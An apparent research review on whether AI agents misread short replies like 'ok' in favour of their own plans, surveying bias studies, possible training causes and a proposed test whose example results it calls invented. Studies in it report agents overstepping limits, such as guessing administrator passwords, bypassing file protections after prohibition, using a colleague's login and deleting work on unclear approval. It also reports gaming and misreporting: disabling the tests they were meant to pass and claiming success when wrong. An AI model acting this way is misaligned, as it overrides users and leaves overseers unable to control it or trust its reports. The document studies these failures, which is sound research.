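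The researchers had Qwen3-max write 1,016 questions with search queries, and kept the 712 that three other models rated highly. They ran these queries on Google, and three people independently judged what the next step should be. The researchers kept only the cases where all three people agreed, which left 245 where the results were irrelevant and the model should search again, and 209 where it should open a page. The table shows how often each model chose wrongly.

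| Model | Should search again: agentic | Should search again: observer | Should open a page: agentic | Should open a page: observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 13% | 2% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 18% | 5% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 38% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 41% | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 75% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen3-max | 74% | 59% | 2% | 3% |

When the results were useless, the models made 14 to 39 percentage points more errors in the agentic mode. A general tendency to act can't explain this, because searching again is as much an action as opening a page. When the results were useful, the models made slightly fewer errors in the agentic mode. In both cases, they were more likely to continue with a query that appeared to be their own.

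The measures d′ and c from the previous section show this more precisely, if we count searching again as holding back. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, d′ was 2.42 in the observer mode and 2.40 in the agentic mode, so it distinguished good results from bad ones about equally well in both. But its lean toward continuing, c, rose from 0.07 to 0.78. GPT-4.1 changed similarly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro also became worse at distinguishing good results from bad ones.

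Being ready to continue isn't always harmful. If nine in ten queries returned something useful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rates imply that it would be wrong about 6% of the time in the agentic mode and 10% in the observer mode. Persistence looked harmful on the benchmark because more than half of the queries failed. But the results on the page were the same in both modes, so they can't justify the difference between the modes.

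### Ownership or format?

The two modes differ in more than apparent authorship. In the agentic mode a search has already taken place, and the usual next step is to open a page. In the observer mode the model hasn't used any tool yet, so searching may seem the natural first step. A model could therefore search more often in the observer mode even if it didn't favour the query.

The researchers also inserted the query into the conversation, so all but one of the models tested were shown a query they had not written as if it were their own. The exception was Qwen3-max, whose gap of 15 points was one of the smallest.

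The researchers did rule out simple properties of the search results as an explanation. When a model was right in one mode and wrong in the other, 92% of the changes went in the expected direction, and the researchers could not predict which cases would change from eighteen such properties, including the number and length of the results. But this check can't show whether authorship or format caused the changes, because the two always changed together.

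In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer, placed either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the measure. They tested all four options for each question, so this higher confidence often applied to answers the models would not have chosen. The comparison doesn't establish whether the models trusted themselves too much or users too little.

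Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, kept the format fixed. Their agents searched small collections of documents about invented people and events. Each agent started with a user message summarising ten steps of earlier work that had led nowhere. One version described this as the agent's own work, and the other as notes from a previous assistant. None of the ten models showed a detectable difference between the two versions in how often it switched to a more productive approach.

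Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated work more favourably when its place in the conversation implied that it was theirs, but telling them it was theirs had little effect. This could reconcile these results. A working agent's proposal appears in its own earlier message, so the experiments that change the format are closer to real use. Those experiments suggest that an agent could favour its own proposal in practice, though nobody yet knows whether authorship or the conversation's format is responsible.

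### The pull of earlier work

Xiao and Yu also found that earlier work can hinder an agent no matter who did it. In one of their tasks, the agent had to identify which organisation the curator of a fictional event had founded. They gave the agent a history of ten searches that pursued a dead end, the event's organising committee. For comparison, they gave it an equally long history of searches on unrelated documents.

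Eight of the nine models tested switched to the right trail less often after the dead-end history. The drop was between 4 and 17 points for seven of them, including 15 for Claude Opus 5, and 64 points for Qwen3-Next. Most models still switched in more than 80% of runs, so the effect was usually weak.

This matters for agents because their plans usually follow a lot of related work. If an agent has spent an hour replacing the old tests, its history is full of steps that make deleting them look like the obvious way to finish. Those steps could influence how it reads "ok" even if another agent had done the work. The reading would still be biased towards the plan, but attachment to its own choices would not be the cause.

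### Sticking with a first answer

People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested language models for this bias. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice and let it answer again. The advice, which supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank.

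The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Hiding an earlier answer is hard with people, who remember what they said. In the main experiment, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 85% with the answer hidden and 39% with it shown. When the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer if the first one was shown.

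Part of this difference may be harmless, because a model that can't see its first answer has to choose again from scratch, and some of its changes will be random. The model's confidence, which the researchers estimated from the probabilities it gave to each option, is stronger evidence. With blank advice, which gave the model no new information about the question, its confidence was almost exactly right when its first answer was hidden and 21 points too high when that answer was visible.

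The researchers also checked that the model wasn't just copying the answer it saw. In an easy task about even numbers, they replaced its first answer with a wrong one, and it changed that answer in about three quarters of trials. Then they repeated the latitude experiment but told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. The effect disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33% of trials when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden.

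That last result is the best evidence that ownership itself matters, but Xiao and Yu found no effect in their comparison. The two studies used different models and tasks. Models may also abandon an answer to a factual question more readily than ten steps of search history, or the effect may be weaker in newer models. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, were also more likely to keep an answer when it was visible, but both models are now old.

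*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up, argues that a model's stated confidence reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, while the probabilities it assigns to its words track the evidence better. If that holds for agents, an agent's statement that it is sure the user approved would be weak evidence that the user did. The probabilities aren't fully reliable either, since the 21-point excess in the earlier study came from them.

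*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct an error in their own output even though they correct the same error when it comes from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average rate of this failure at 64.5% across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" reduced that rate by 89.3%, so the models mostly had the knowledge they needed. An agent that wrongly describes the old tests as obsolete might therefore miss its mistake, even if it would have caught the same mistake in a user's message. It would then read "ok" as agreement with a proposal it had no reason to make.

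### Failing investments and early commitment

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic experiment on people. OpenAI's o4-mini played a finance executive who gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions. After learning how that division had done over five years, the model split another $20 million between the two. In a second version, a predecessor had made the first investment.

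People in the original experiment were most likely to escalate when they were responsible for a choice that had gone badly. After poor results, the model instead gave the original division less when the first choice was its own (an average of $4.65 million) than when it was the predecessor's ($5.18 million). This is evidence against a general attachment to one's own choices, but it comes from only one model, which may have recognised a famous experiment. The model also had ten years of financial figures to go on, while an agent reading "ok" has very little information.

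The same model did escalate under other conditions. When two copies had to agree on the investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one of them only advised. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for more than twenty years and held stock options tied to it. It gave that division 69% of the money on average. This result doesn't isolate the effect of an earlier choice, because there was no version without these pressures and the stock options gave the character a selfish reason to support the division.

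Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for commitment in a model's internal states. They ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its internal states at the fourth step. On questions where these states were more alike, the runs tended to vary less in length, with a moderate correlation of −0.35 between similarity and variation.

However, the runs had often retrieved the same documents, and the relationship nearly vanished once the researchers controlled for the similarity of the retrieved text. The internal states were also about as similar on questions the agent consistently got wrong as on those it usually got right. The measure therefore detects stable behaviour but cannot show that an agent settled too early. The researchers compared separate runs and did not examine whether an agent failed to change course within a run, so their study provides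 little evidence about whether an agent would reconsider its plan after a reply.

An agent that reconsiders a choice may still look mainly for evidence that supports it. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models guess a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing new sets and learning whether they fitted the rule. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers" and a model guesses "even numbers going up by two". Testing 8, 10 and 12 can't show that the guess is wrong, because that set fits both rules. Testing 1, 5 and 20 would, because it fits only the real one. In all eleven model setups, the models proposed more sets that fitted their own guess than sets that contradicted it.

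The study had no condition in which the guess came from someone else, so it can't show whether models favour a guess because it is their own. It does suggest how checking could go wrong after an unclear reply. An agent that takes "ok" as permission to delete the old tests might check that no program uses them and treat the result as confirmation. The result would support deleting the tests, but it wouldn't show what the user meant.

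### Giving in to objections

The evidence that models yield to disagreement is at least as strong, and some of it comes from the same experiments. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's changes in confidence with those that Bayes' rule would justify. When the model's first answer was hidden, disagreement lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as justified. When the answer was visible, disagreement still lowered confidence about twice as much as justified, after allowing for the boost from seeing the answer. Agreement changed confidence by close to the justified amount.

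Some of these reversals were unjustified. When the researchers described the adviser as 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, its disagreement contained no information. Yet the model usually switched if its first answer was hidden and its confidence in that answer had been below 77%.

The objection in that study was presented as coming from a model, and people may have a stronger influence. Xiao and Yu cite three studies from 2026 in which users changed the answers of models without tools by pressuring them or stating beliefs. In Xiao and Yu's own experiment, the user began by naming a wrong answer, said they weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models the researchers could compare. They detected no effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

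GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong mainly by failing to find the evidence against the user's suggestion, possibly because they searched for the name the user had mentioned. Sol never adopted the user's answer after opening a document with that evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened such documents about as often with a suggestion as without one, but its accuracy still fell. In every case, the user made the suggestion before the agent had an answer of its own, so the experiment tests whether agents defer to a suggestion, not whether they reverse an earlier choice.

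Models may also differ in whether their own earlier work or the user's suggestion influences them more. Dead-end work reduced switching by 15 points in Claude Opus 5 and by 5 points in GPT-5.6 Sol. The user's wrong suggestion reduced it by 42 points in Sol but had no detectable effect in Opus 5. If these differences carried over to short replies, Opus 5 would be more likely to continue with its plan, and Sol more likely to drop it. This is only a guess, because the tasks are very different from reading an "ok".

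### What the two tendencies predict for short replies

The earlier example about the old tests shows how the two tendencies might combine. In that example, an unbiased agent that received an "ok" after the announced deletion lowered its estimate from 80% to 67% that the user approves.

An agent that is too confident in its own proposal might start at 90% and end at 82%. An agent prone to yielding might start at 80% but treat the lukewarm reply as two pieces of evidence, and end at 50%. An agent that makes both errors would end at 69%, almost the same as the unbiased agent. An agent could therefore behave well after "ok" because its two errors cancel, and it might go badly wrong after a reply that triggers only one of them.

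Neither tendency would lead the agent to go ahead after a clear "no". Suppose "no" is fifty times as common among users who don't want the deletion as among those who do. The unbiased agent's estimate that the user wants the deletion would fall from 80% to 7%, and the overconfident agent's from 90% to 15%. Even if the deletion were easy to undo, an agent would need to start at about 96% before acting was better than asking. A moderate preference for its own plan therefore explains bretonium's "No" incident poorly. A failure to follow the instruction, or confusion over the change of mode, fits better.

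The table lists what to expect from each tendency if the agent had asked, "Shall I delete the old tests?" No experiment has tested these predictions.

| Reply | Favouring its own plan | Yielding |
|---|---|---|
| "ok" | Deletes the tests, even if the context suggests the user has only read the message | Usually deletes them too, because the word contains no objection |
| "fine" | Deletes the tests and ignores any sign of reluctance | May hear annoyance, and apologise, keep the tests or offer another plan |
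| "no" | Keeps the tests for now, but may look for another way to get rid of them | Keeps the tests, and may also abandon parts of the repair that the user never questioned |

After a direct question, "ok" does little to distinguish an agent that favours its plan from one that yields, because both will usually delete the tests, which is also what most users want. "Fine" should distinguish them better. After "no", an agent that favours its plan might move the tests to a folder that the system empties every night, while one that yields might stop fixing the payment software altogether.

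## Training pressures that could cause the bias

Developers usually train an agent's model in several stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate examples of good work (fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. Rewards can come from automatic tests or people's ratings. Any of these stages could teach a model to read unclear replies in favour of its plan, but no study found so far traces a misread short reply to a training cause, so the evidence below is about related behaviour.

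### Continuing a visible sequence

A model trained to imitate recorded work can often predict the next step in two ways. Suppose a recording shows an agent selecting red curtains for a user who asked for them, then clicking "buy". The model can predict the click by checking the curtains against the request, or by learning that a purchase usually follows once every option has a selection. The two methods predict the click equally well, so training doesn't necessarily favour the one that checks. A model that learned the shortcut might delete the old tests after an "ok" because the conversation had been leading up to it, whatever the user meant.

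*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* provides the best evidence for this. The researchers took 400 moments from the middle of recorded tasks in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (a laboratory) and WebShop (an online shop). They replaced the user's task with "xxxx" but kept the history and the current situation. Five models responded ten times to each moment, and could either act or ask the user a question.

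The models acted more often when the context suggested a next step. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe can obviously open the safe next, while one that has the phone but nowhere to take it still has to choose what to do. The table shows how often GPT-5.6-Sol acted in each kind of situation.

| Environment | Context suggested a next step | A choice was still open |
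|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| WebShop | 100% | 89.2% |

The two kinds of situation may have differed in other ways. Some of these actions were also harmless, since opening a safe doesn't commit the user to anything the way a purchase does. In one WebShop case, the history showed the agent selecting grey curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated the user's goal, but it bought the curtains, "assuming 'grey' was the intended constraint (otherwise why click it?)". It treated the agent's earlier choice as evidence of what the user wanted, which is the same mistake as counting a plan as evidence that the plan is right.

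Models often recognised that information was missing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged this in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions and acted anyway.

A more realistic version of the test left the task readable but incomplete or contradictory. For example, a rule that sent hotter materials to a red box and cooler ones to a green box was changed to mention only "the box". The models could ask for the missing details, but in 82% of 2,250 attempts they asked no questions. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 84% of the laboratory tasks with full instructions and 52% with the damaged ones. It asked no questions in 59 of the 62 attempts that failed only because of the damage.

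To test whether training contributes to this, the researchers fine-tuned seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on recorded tasks with complete descriptions. They measured attention, the weights that control how much each part of the input contributes to the model's output. During training, attention to the task generally fell and attention to the current situation rose. These changes are weak evidence on their own, because a model can also get information about the task from later parts of the text.

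They therefore also tested the models' behaviour by changing the task so that the recorded next action became wrong. For example, if the user now wanted red, a model that still selected blue was repeating an unsuitable action. Between the 20th and the 800th training step, this repetition became more common in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In ALFWorld, the rate rose from 11% to 43% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2% to 19% for Qwen3-32B. The final rate was below 20% in 15 of the 21 combinations, so most models hadn't stopped using the task description.

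Training on examples that restate the task before every action did not prevent the problem. One model trained this way wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, but then put a phone in a drawer. Reinforcement learning, tested on only one small model, also increased repetition.

### A training loss that makes the task matter

The same researchers designed a correction called Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood, or TPNLL. Negative log-likelihood is a cost that is high when a model considers a response improbable. For each recorded response, TPNLL compares the cost under the real task with the cost under a similar but different task:

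ρ = cost under the replacement task / cost under the real task

A high ρ means that the model's prediction depends heavily on the task. Training then minimises

ordinary loss + (λ / B) × Σ max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

where ρ₀ is the ratio before fine-tuning, B is the number of examples in a batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (0.3 in the main experiments). The sum runs over the batch.

Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model's loss on a response is 0.5 under the real task and 1.0 under the replacement, so ρ₀ is 2. The losses later fall to 0.10 and 0.15. The model now predicts the response better, but ρ has fallen to 1.5, so the response depends less on the task. The penalty for this example is 0.3 × (log 2 − log 1.5), or about 0.09, before averaging over the batch. If ρ had stayed at 2 or risen, there would be no penalty.

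On task types absent from training, TPNLL raised average success from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B, and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The replacement tasks had to be similar to the real ones. Random replacements gave about the same success as ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the model already gave the recorded response a low probability when the task was unrelated. A related method for reinforcement learning cut unsuitable repetition in WebShop from 35% to 28%.

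These experiments varied the task but not the user's reply. A more direct test would keep the task and the proposal fixed and change the reply from "ok" to "hm" or "no". If fine-tuning made models less responsive to changes in the task but no less responsive to changes in the reply, this explanation would be much weaker.

### Rewarding finished tasks when nobody can answer

Reinforcement learning for coding agents often rewards changes that pass a set of tests. If no user is available during training, asking a question brings no reward. Suppose a task has two plausible readings, and the agent's best guess is right 70% of the time. A correct result scores 1, any other result scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.05 for the extra turn. If a user answers, the agent's chance of success rises to 95%.

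| What the agent does | Nobody can answer | A user answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Asks, then acts | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| Stops | 0 | 0 |

If r is the chance of getting an answer, asking earns 0.70 + 0.25r − 0.05 on average, which beats guessing only when r is above 20%. When r is zero, training discourages questions however uncertain the agent is. It also discourages stopping, because stopping earns nothing, while even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns something on average.

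The example also leaves out the harm from a wrong guess. If a wrong guess carried a penalty of 9, as the unwanted permanent deletion did in the earlier calculation, guessing would earn 0.70 − 0.30 × 9 = −2.0, and stopping would be better. Automatic tests often don't penalise such harm. *SNARE* (2026), a study of overeager coding agents, points out that common benchmarks count a task as a success even if the agent also did things outside the task's scope. A reward that worked the same way would not discourage an agent from deleting an unrelated folder while making a correct repair.

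*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) makes a similar argument about feedback. A coding agent gets an immediate error when it misspells a field name, but usually no signal when it misunderstands what a business wants. The paper argues that this teaches agents to treat code that runs as a finished task. In its experiments with business software, agents almost always reported success, even when they were wrong. The paper didn't test whether training a model with different feedback would change this.

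In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also blame training models to complete tasks, but they didn't run a training experiment either. They gave eight models software repairs with obstacles, such as a folder that only an administrator could unlock. When an obstacle required outside help, agents saw enough evidence to recognise this in 98.6% of runs, but in about a third they kept going until the 80-step limit. Some guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

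The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person and told the agents that not finishing was acceptable. The share of runs that hit a limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Most of the models could therefore still stop despite being trained for completion, although Qwen3-Coder-30B hardly used the tool. A harness that gives the agent no good way to stop may be as much a cause of runs hitting a limit as the training is.

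In its launch announcement for Kimi K3, Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations (Kimi, 2026). The company says that because training particularly emphasised long, difficult tasks, the model may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when the user's intent is ambiguous. It advises developers who need firm boundaries to write them into the agent's instructions.

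Independent tests in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* support the description of the behaviour. When asked only a question, Kimi K3 took action about twice as often as the next-highest model. It also kept bypassing file protections after written instructions forbade this, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, so Moonshot's advice may not always be enough.

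The evidence that training on long tasks is the cause is weaker. The model's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), highlights reinforcement learning for long tasks, but the launch announcement doesn't compare K3 with a version trained on shorter tasks. The three models in the independent tests also overstepped in different ways. Without the written prohibition, GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed file protections most often, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's login details. If training on long tasks simply made models more proactive, the same model would probably overstep most often in both cases.

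A fairer test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, but add penalties for unwanted changes and users who answer questions to the training of only one. If both copies guessed equally often, reward for completion would not explain the guessing.

### Raters who score one reply at a time

Developers also train models on people's preferences. A rater usually reads a conversation and ranks several possible next replies. A question such as "Do you want me to delete the tests, or have you only read my message?" may look less helpful than a reply that goes ahead with the task, because the rater can't see the mistake that the question would have prevented.

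In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that this makes raters favour complete answers based on a guess. They didn't measure raters' preferences, but they tested an alternative using factual questions that different people might mean differently, such as ones about "football". Simulated users replied to each clarifying question, and the researchers scored the question by whether those users then got the answers they wanted. If a clarifying question and a direct answer did equally well, the researchers preferred the direct answer.

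Three small open models that could either answer or ask a question asked more often after training on these scores. Llama 2 asked in 56% of cases, up from 12%, Llama 3 in 57%, up from 40%, and Gemma in 61%, up from 43%. Their answers also improved by about 1 to 4 points on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both wrong answers and missing ones.

This shows that scoring later turns can make models ask more, but not that scoring single replies had made them ask less. The researchers compared the two kinds of scoring only in models that always asked a question. In those models, scoring later turns gave results 4 to 6 points better than using a reward model built from 3.8 million preferences about single replies, so the models learned to ask better questions.

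The trained models also learned little about when to ask for clarification. Llama 2 correctly distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones 53.7% of the time, while asking for clarification equally often but at random would have scored 52.1%. An agent trained this way might ask for clarification after a clear "yes, delete them" nearly as often as after an unclear "ok".

Later methods try to reward the right questions. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores each reply by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) removes a clarifying exchange from the conversation and measures how much the model's probability of the correct answer falls. An attempt without questions earns no such reward, so this method would do little for a model that never asks. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) rewards questions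 for the details they recover, and also trains the model with users who may stop answering at any time. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses a reward that combines what the model learns immediately with the average outcome of possible later turns.

Finding something out isn't always useful, however. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose. They run the same conversation forward several times with the question and several times without it, and define

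value of a question = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

A small second model learns to predict the value of asking a question compared with carrying on, which includes any questions the agent would have asked anyway. The agent asks when the predicted value is above zero. By this measure, asking what "ok" meant has no value if the agent would ignore the answer. With Qwen3-4B, the method had the best average score in all ten test settings and beat the strongest alternative by 13.2 percentage points on a travel task.

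Other results suggest that asking too few questions is often not the main problem. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) gave an agent a bonus for repairing gaps in a conversation, such as by asking a user to repeat something. The bonus rarely changed which attempts training favoured, and success on unfamiliar tasks didn't change. The agent's main difficulty was recognising which requirement was still open. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question left task completion about the same (43.4% before and 42.1% after) but raised the average number of steps from 28 to 38.

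Researchers could easily test the claim about raters by showing one group of raters only the next reply and another group the rest of the conversation too. If both groups chose clarifying questions equally often, scoring single replies would not explain why models avoid asking.

### Simulated users who nearly always approve

Training an agent through conversation takes more users than most developers can hire, so they often use language models to simulate users. If these simulated users accept nearly everything the agent proposes, the agent can learn to treat any short reply to a proposal as a yes.

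*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,856 chatbot conversations in which GPT models played the user with 2,124 in which the users were 146 people. In both groups, the users had the chatbot help them plan trips, meals, gifts or ways to learn a skill.

| | Simulated users | Human users |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
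| Gave no feedback | 0.3% | 71.7% |
| Gave some negative feedback | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Promised to follow the suggestions | 95.6% | 13.6% |
| Average words or word pieces per message | 178 | 37 |

Most of the human users moved on without saying whether they liked a suggestion, and they weren't especially critical. An agent that had practised only with the simulated users would have almost no experience of users moving on like this.

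In the earlier calculation, an unbiased agent expected users to want what it proposes 80% of the time, and it put the chance of approval at 67% after "ok". If training had taught it to expect this 98% of the time, it would put the chance at 96% after the same "ok".

The connection to real agents is uncertain, because liking a travel plan is different from permitting a deletion and developers seldom publish how often their simulated users refuse. The simulated users also wrote messages nearly five times as long as people did. An agent trained with them might see hardly any one-word replies, and could then misread "ok" through lack of practice rather than because it had learned that "ok" means yes.

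Some methods for teaching models to ask questions have a related weakness. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, the simulated user has a precise goal. A model trained with such a user may learn to ask what "ok" meant, but not what to do when the answer is also ambiguous, such as "fine".

If agents trained with agreeable and disagreeable simulated users later read "ok" in the same way, agreeable users could not be the cause.

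### Which causes predict plan-directed bias

The four causes would lead to different behaviour when the agent proposes leaving something alone. The table uses the earlier example of an agent that asks whether to change a setting or leave it, and gets a reply that careful readers could interpret either way.

| Possible cause | After "Shall I change it?" | After "Shall I leave it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a visible sequence | Changes it | Usually leaves it |
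| Reward for finished tasks | Changes it | Changes it, if that seems necessary to finish |
| Raters who prefer answers | Doesn't ask, and acts on the likelier reading | Doesn't ask, and acts on the likelier reading |
| Agreeable simulated users | Changes it | Leaves it |

A habit of continuing visible sequences would tend to bias an agent towards its plan, because the proposal is usually the most obvious guide to what comes next. The habit should be just as strong if another agent wrote the plan. It could also work against the plan. If an agent has edited twenty settings and then proposes leaving the next one alone, the habit may lead it to edit that one too.

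Training with agreeable simulated users could also produce plan-directed bias, provided that the agent sometimes proposed doing nothing. If the simulated users only approved changes, the agent might instead learn that a short reply means "make a change", which is a general eagerness to act rather than a bias toward its own plan.

Reward for finished tasks predicts only general eagerness, because finishing earns the reward whatever the agent had proposed.

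If raters prefer answers to clarifying questions, training on their ratings would make an agent less likely to ask what an ambiguous reply meant, but wouldn't determine which reading it chose. After most proposals, approval is the likelier reading, so an agent that chose the likelier reading instead of asking would often follow its plan even if it had no bias towards it.

Commercial models probably go through several of these kinds of training, so their behaviour alone can't show which one causes the bias. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of the same model, changing only one part of the training. They could start with two copies of a small open model, one trained with simulated users who accept 98% of proposals and the other with simulated users who accept half.

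## How the asymmetry could be measured

Nobody has run the test proposed below, and its example results are invented. The test builds on the earlier pair of conversations, in which an agent asks either "Shall I change it?" or "Shall I leave it?" and gets the same reply.

Suppose the payment software is set to retry failed payments, and the agent has found reasons for and against this setting. In one version of the conversation, the agent proposes turning the setting off, and in the other it proposes leaving it on. Everything before the proposal is identical, and the user types the same word in reply. The researchers run each version many times, because a model can respond differently to the same text, and record each time whether the agent changes the setting, leaves it, or asks what the user meant. A setting with only two positions works best, because the agent can then infer from a "no"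 to "Shall I leave it on?" that the user wants it off.

The closest precedent is *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version the friend waits for an instruction, and in the second the friend will go ahead unless somebody objects. The model decides whether to step in. A model that stays out both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and lets it die in the second, so it is favouring inaction rather than either outcome. Gemma-3-12B stayed out both times in 55% of dilemmas and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash stepped in both times in 23%.

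In both versions, however, doing nothing meant answering "no", so a model that merely favoured that word would get the same score. Such preferences can be large. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, compared answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Almost all of this bias came from favouring the word "no" and the option printed last. The proposed test avoids this problem by recording what the agent does to the setting instead of what it writes.

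### Comparing the agent with human readers

The gap is the percentage of runs in which the agent makes the change after proposing it, minus the percentage in which it makes the change after proposing to leave things alone. A positive gap isn't necessarily bias, because "fine" after "Shall I turn it off?" really is some evidence that the user wants it off. So people who haven't seen what the agent did read the same conversations and choose what it should do next. The measure of bias is then

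excess gap = agent's gap − readers' gap

The table shows how often the agent makes the change, and how often readers say it should.

| Reply | Who decides | After "Shall I change it?" | After "Shall I leave it?" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fine" | Agent | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| "Fine" | Readers | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| "No" | Agent | 15% | 70% | −55 |
| "No" | Readers | 5% | 80% | −75 |

After "fine", the excess gap is 30 − 15 = 15 points. After "no", it is −55 − (−75) = 20 points. The gaps after "no" are negative because a refusal should reverse the proposal. The agent usually reverses it, but less often than readers would.

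General eagerness to act would make the agent change things more often after both proposals, so the average of its two rates of change measures that eagerness. After "fine", the agent's average is 55%, only 2.5 points above the readers'. After "no", both averages are 42.5%. Testing only proposals to change something would have shown the agent to be 10 points too ready to act after either reply, without showing why.

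The calculation is more complicated when the agent can ask what the user meant. Suppose that after proposing a change, an agent makes it in 40% of runs, leaves things alone in 10% and asks in 50%. After proposing to leave things alone, it makes the change in 30%, leaves things alone in 60% and asks in 10%. The gap between the two cases is 10 points for making the change but 50 points for leaving things alone. Researchers should therefore report both gaps, and give readers the option of asking too.

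Clarifying questions can also be one-sided. An agent favours its plan if it acts on every "fine" but answers every "no" with "Are you sure?", even though each question looks careful on its own.

### Decisive and careless agents

An excess gap can appear even if the agent has no preference for its plan. Suppose an agent always acts on the most popular reading. If 60% of readers took the reply as a request to change the setting, the agent would change it in 100% of runs. If most readers of the other version took the reply to mean the setting should be left alone, the agent would never change it there. Its gap after "fine" would be 100 points and its excess 85, only because it is more consistent than the readers are as a group. After "no", its gap would be −100 and its excess −25.

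Carelessness has the opposite effect. If an agent agreed with the readers in 73% of runs and flipped a coin in the rest, it would make the change after "no" in 17% and 72% of runs, almost the same as the agent in the table. But its excess gap after "fine" would be slightly negative.

Neither decisiveness nor carelessness alone can therefore explain a positive excess after both replies. The agent would have to be decisive about "fine" and careless about "no", which seems less likely than a preference for its plan. Huang handles a similar problem by fitting two numbers to each model, one for how far a wording shifts its answers and one for how sharply the model switches between them.

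### Varying the plan and its surroundings

Researchers could change only the plan's author to test whether the agent favours its own plan or any plan it can see. They could separately vary what the model is told about authorship and where the text appears. For example, "My plan is to turn it off" and "The reviewer's plan is to turn it off" could each appear in the agent's message or in the user's.

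An agent may respond differently to a proposal that researchers insert than to one it wrote itself, because it might notice the difference. Researchers could instead choose a decision so evenly balanced that the same agent sometimes proposes a change and sometimes proposes making no change, then collect enough runs of each. The facts would be the same in both sets of runs, but the agent's reasons would differ, so readers would need to see those too.

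A test could vary how firmly the agent's reasoning commits to the plan. In one version, the agent might write that turning the setting off is "probably slightly better", and in another that it has decided to turn it off. Both versions should contain the same facts, because extra facts would be legitimate grounds for confidence. If the excess gap were larger when the wording was firmer, the agent would be treating its own commitment as evidence of what the user wants.

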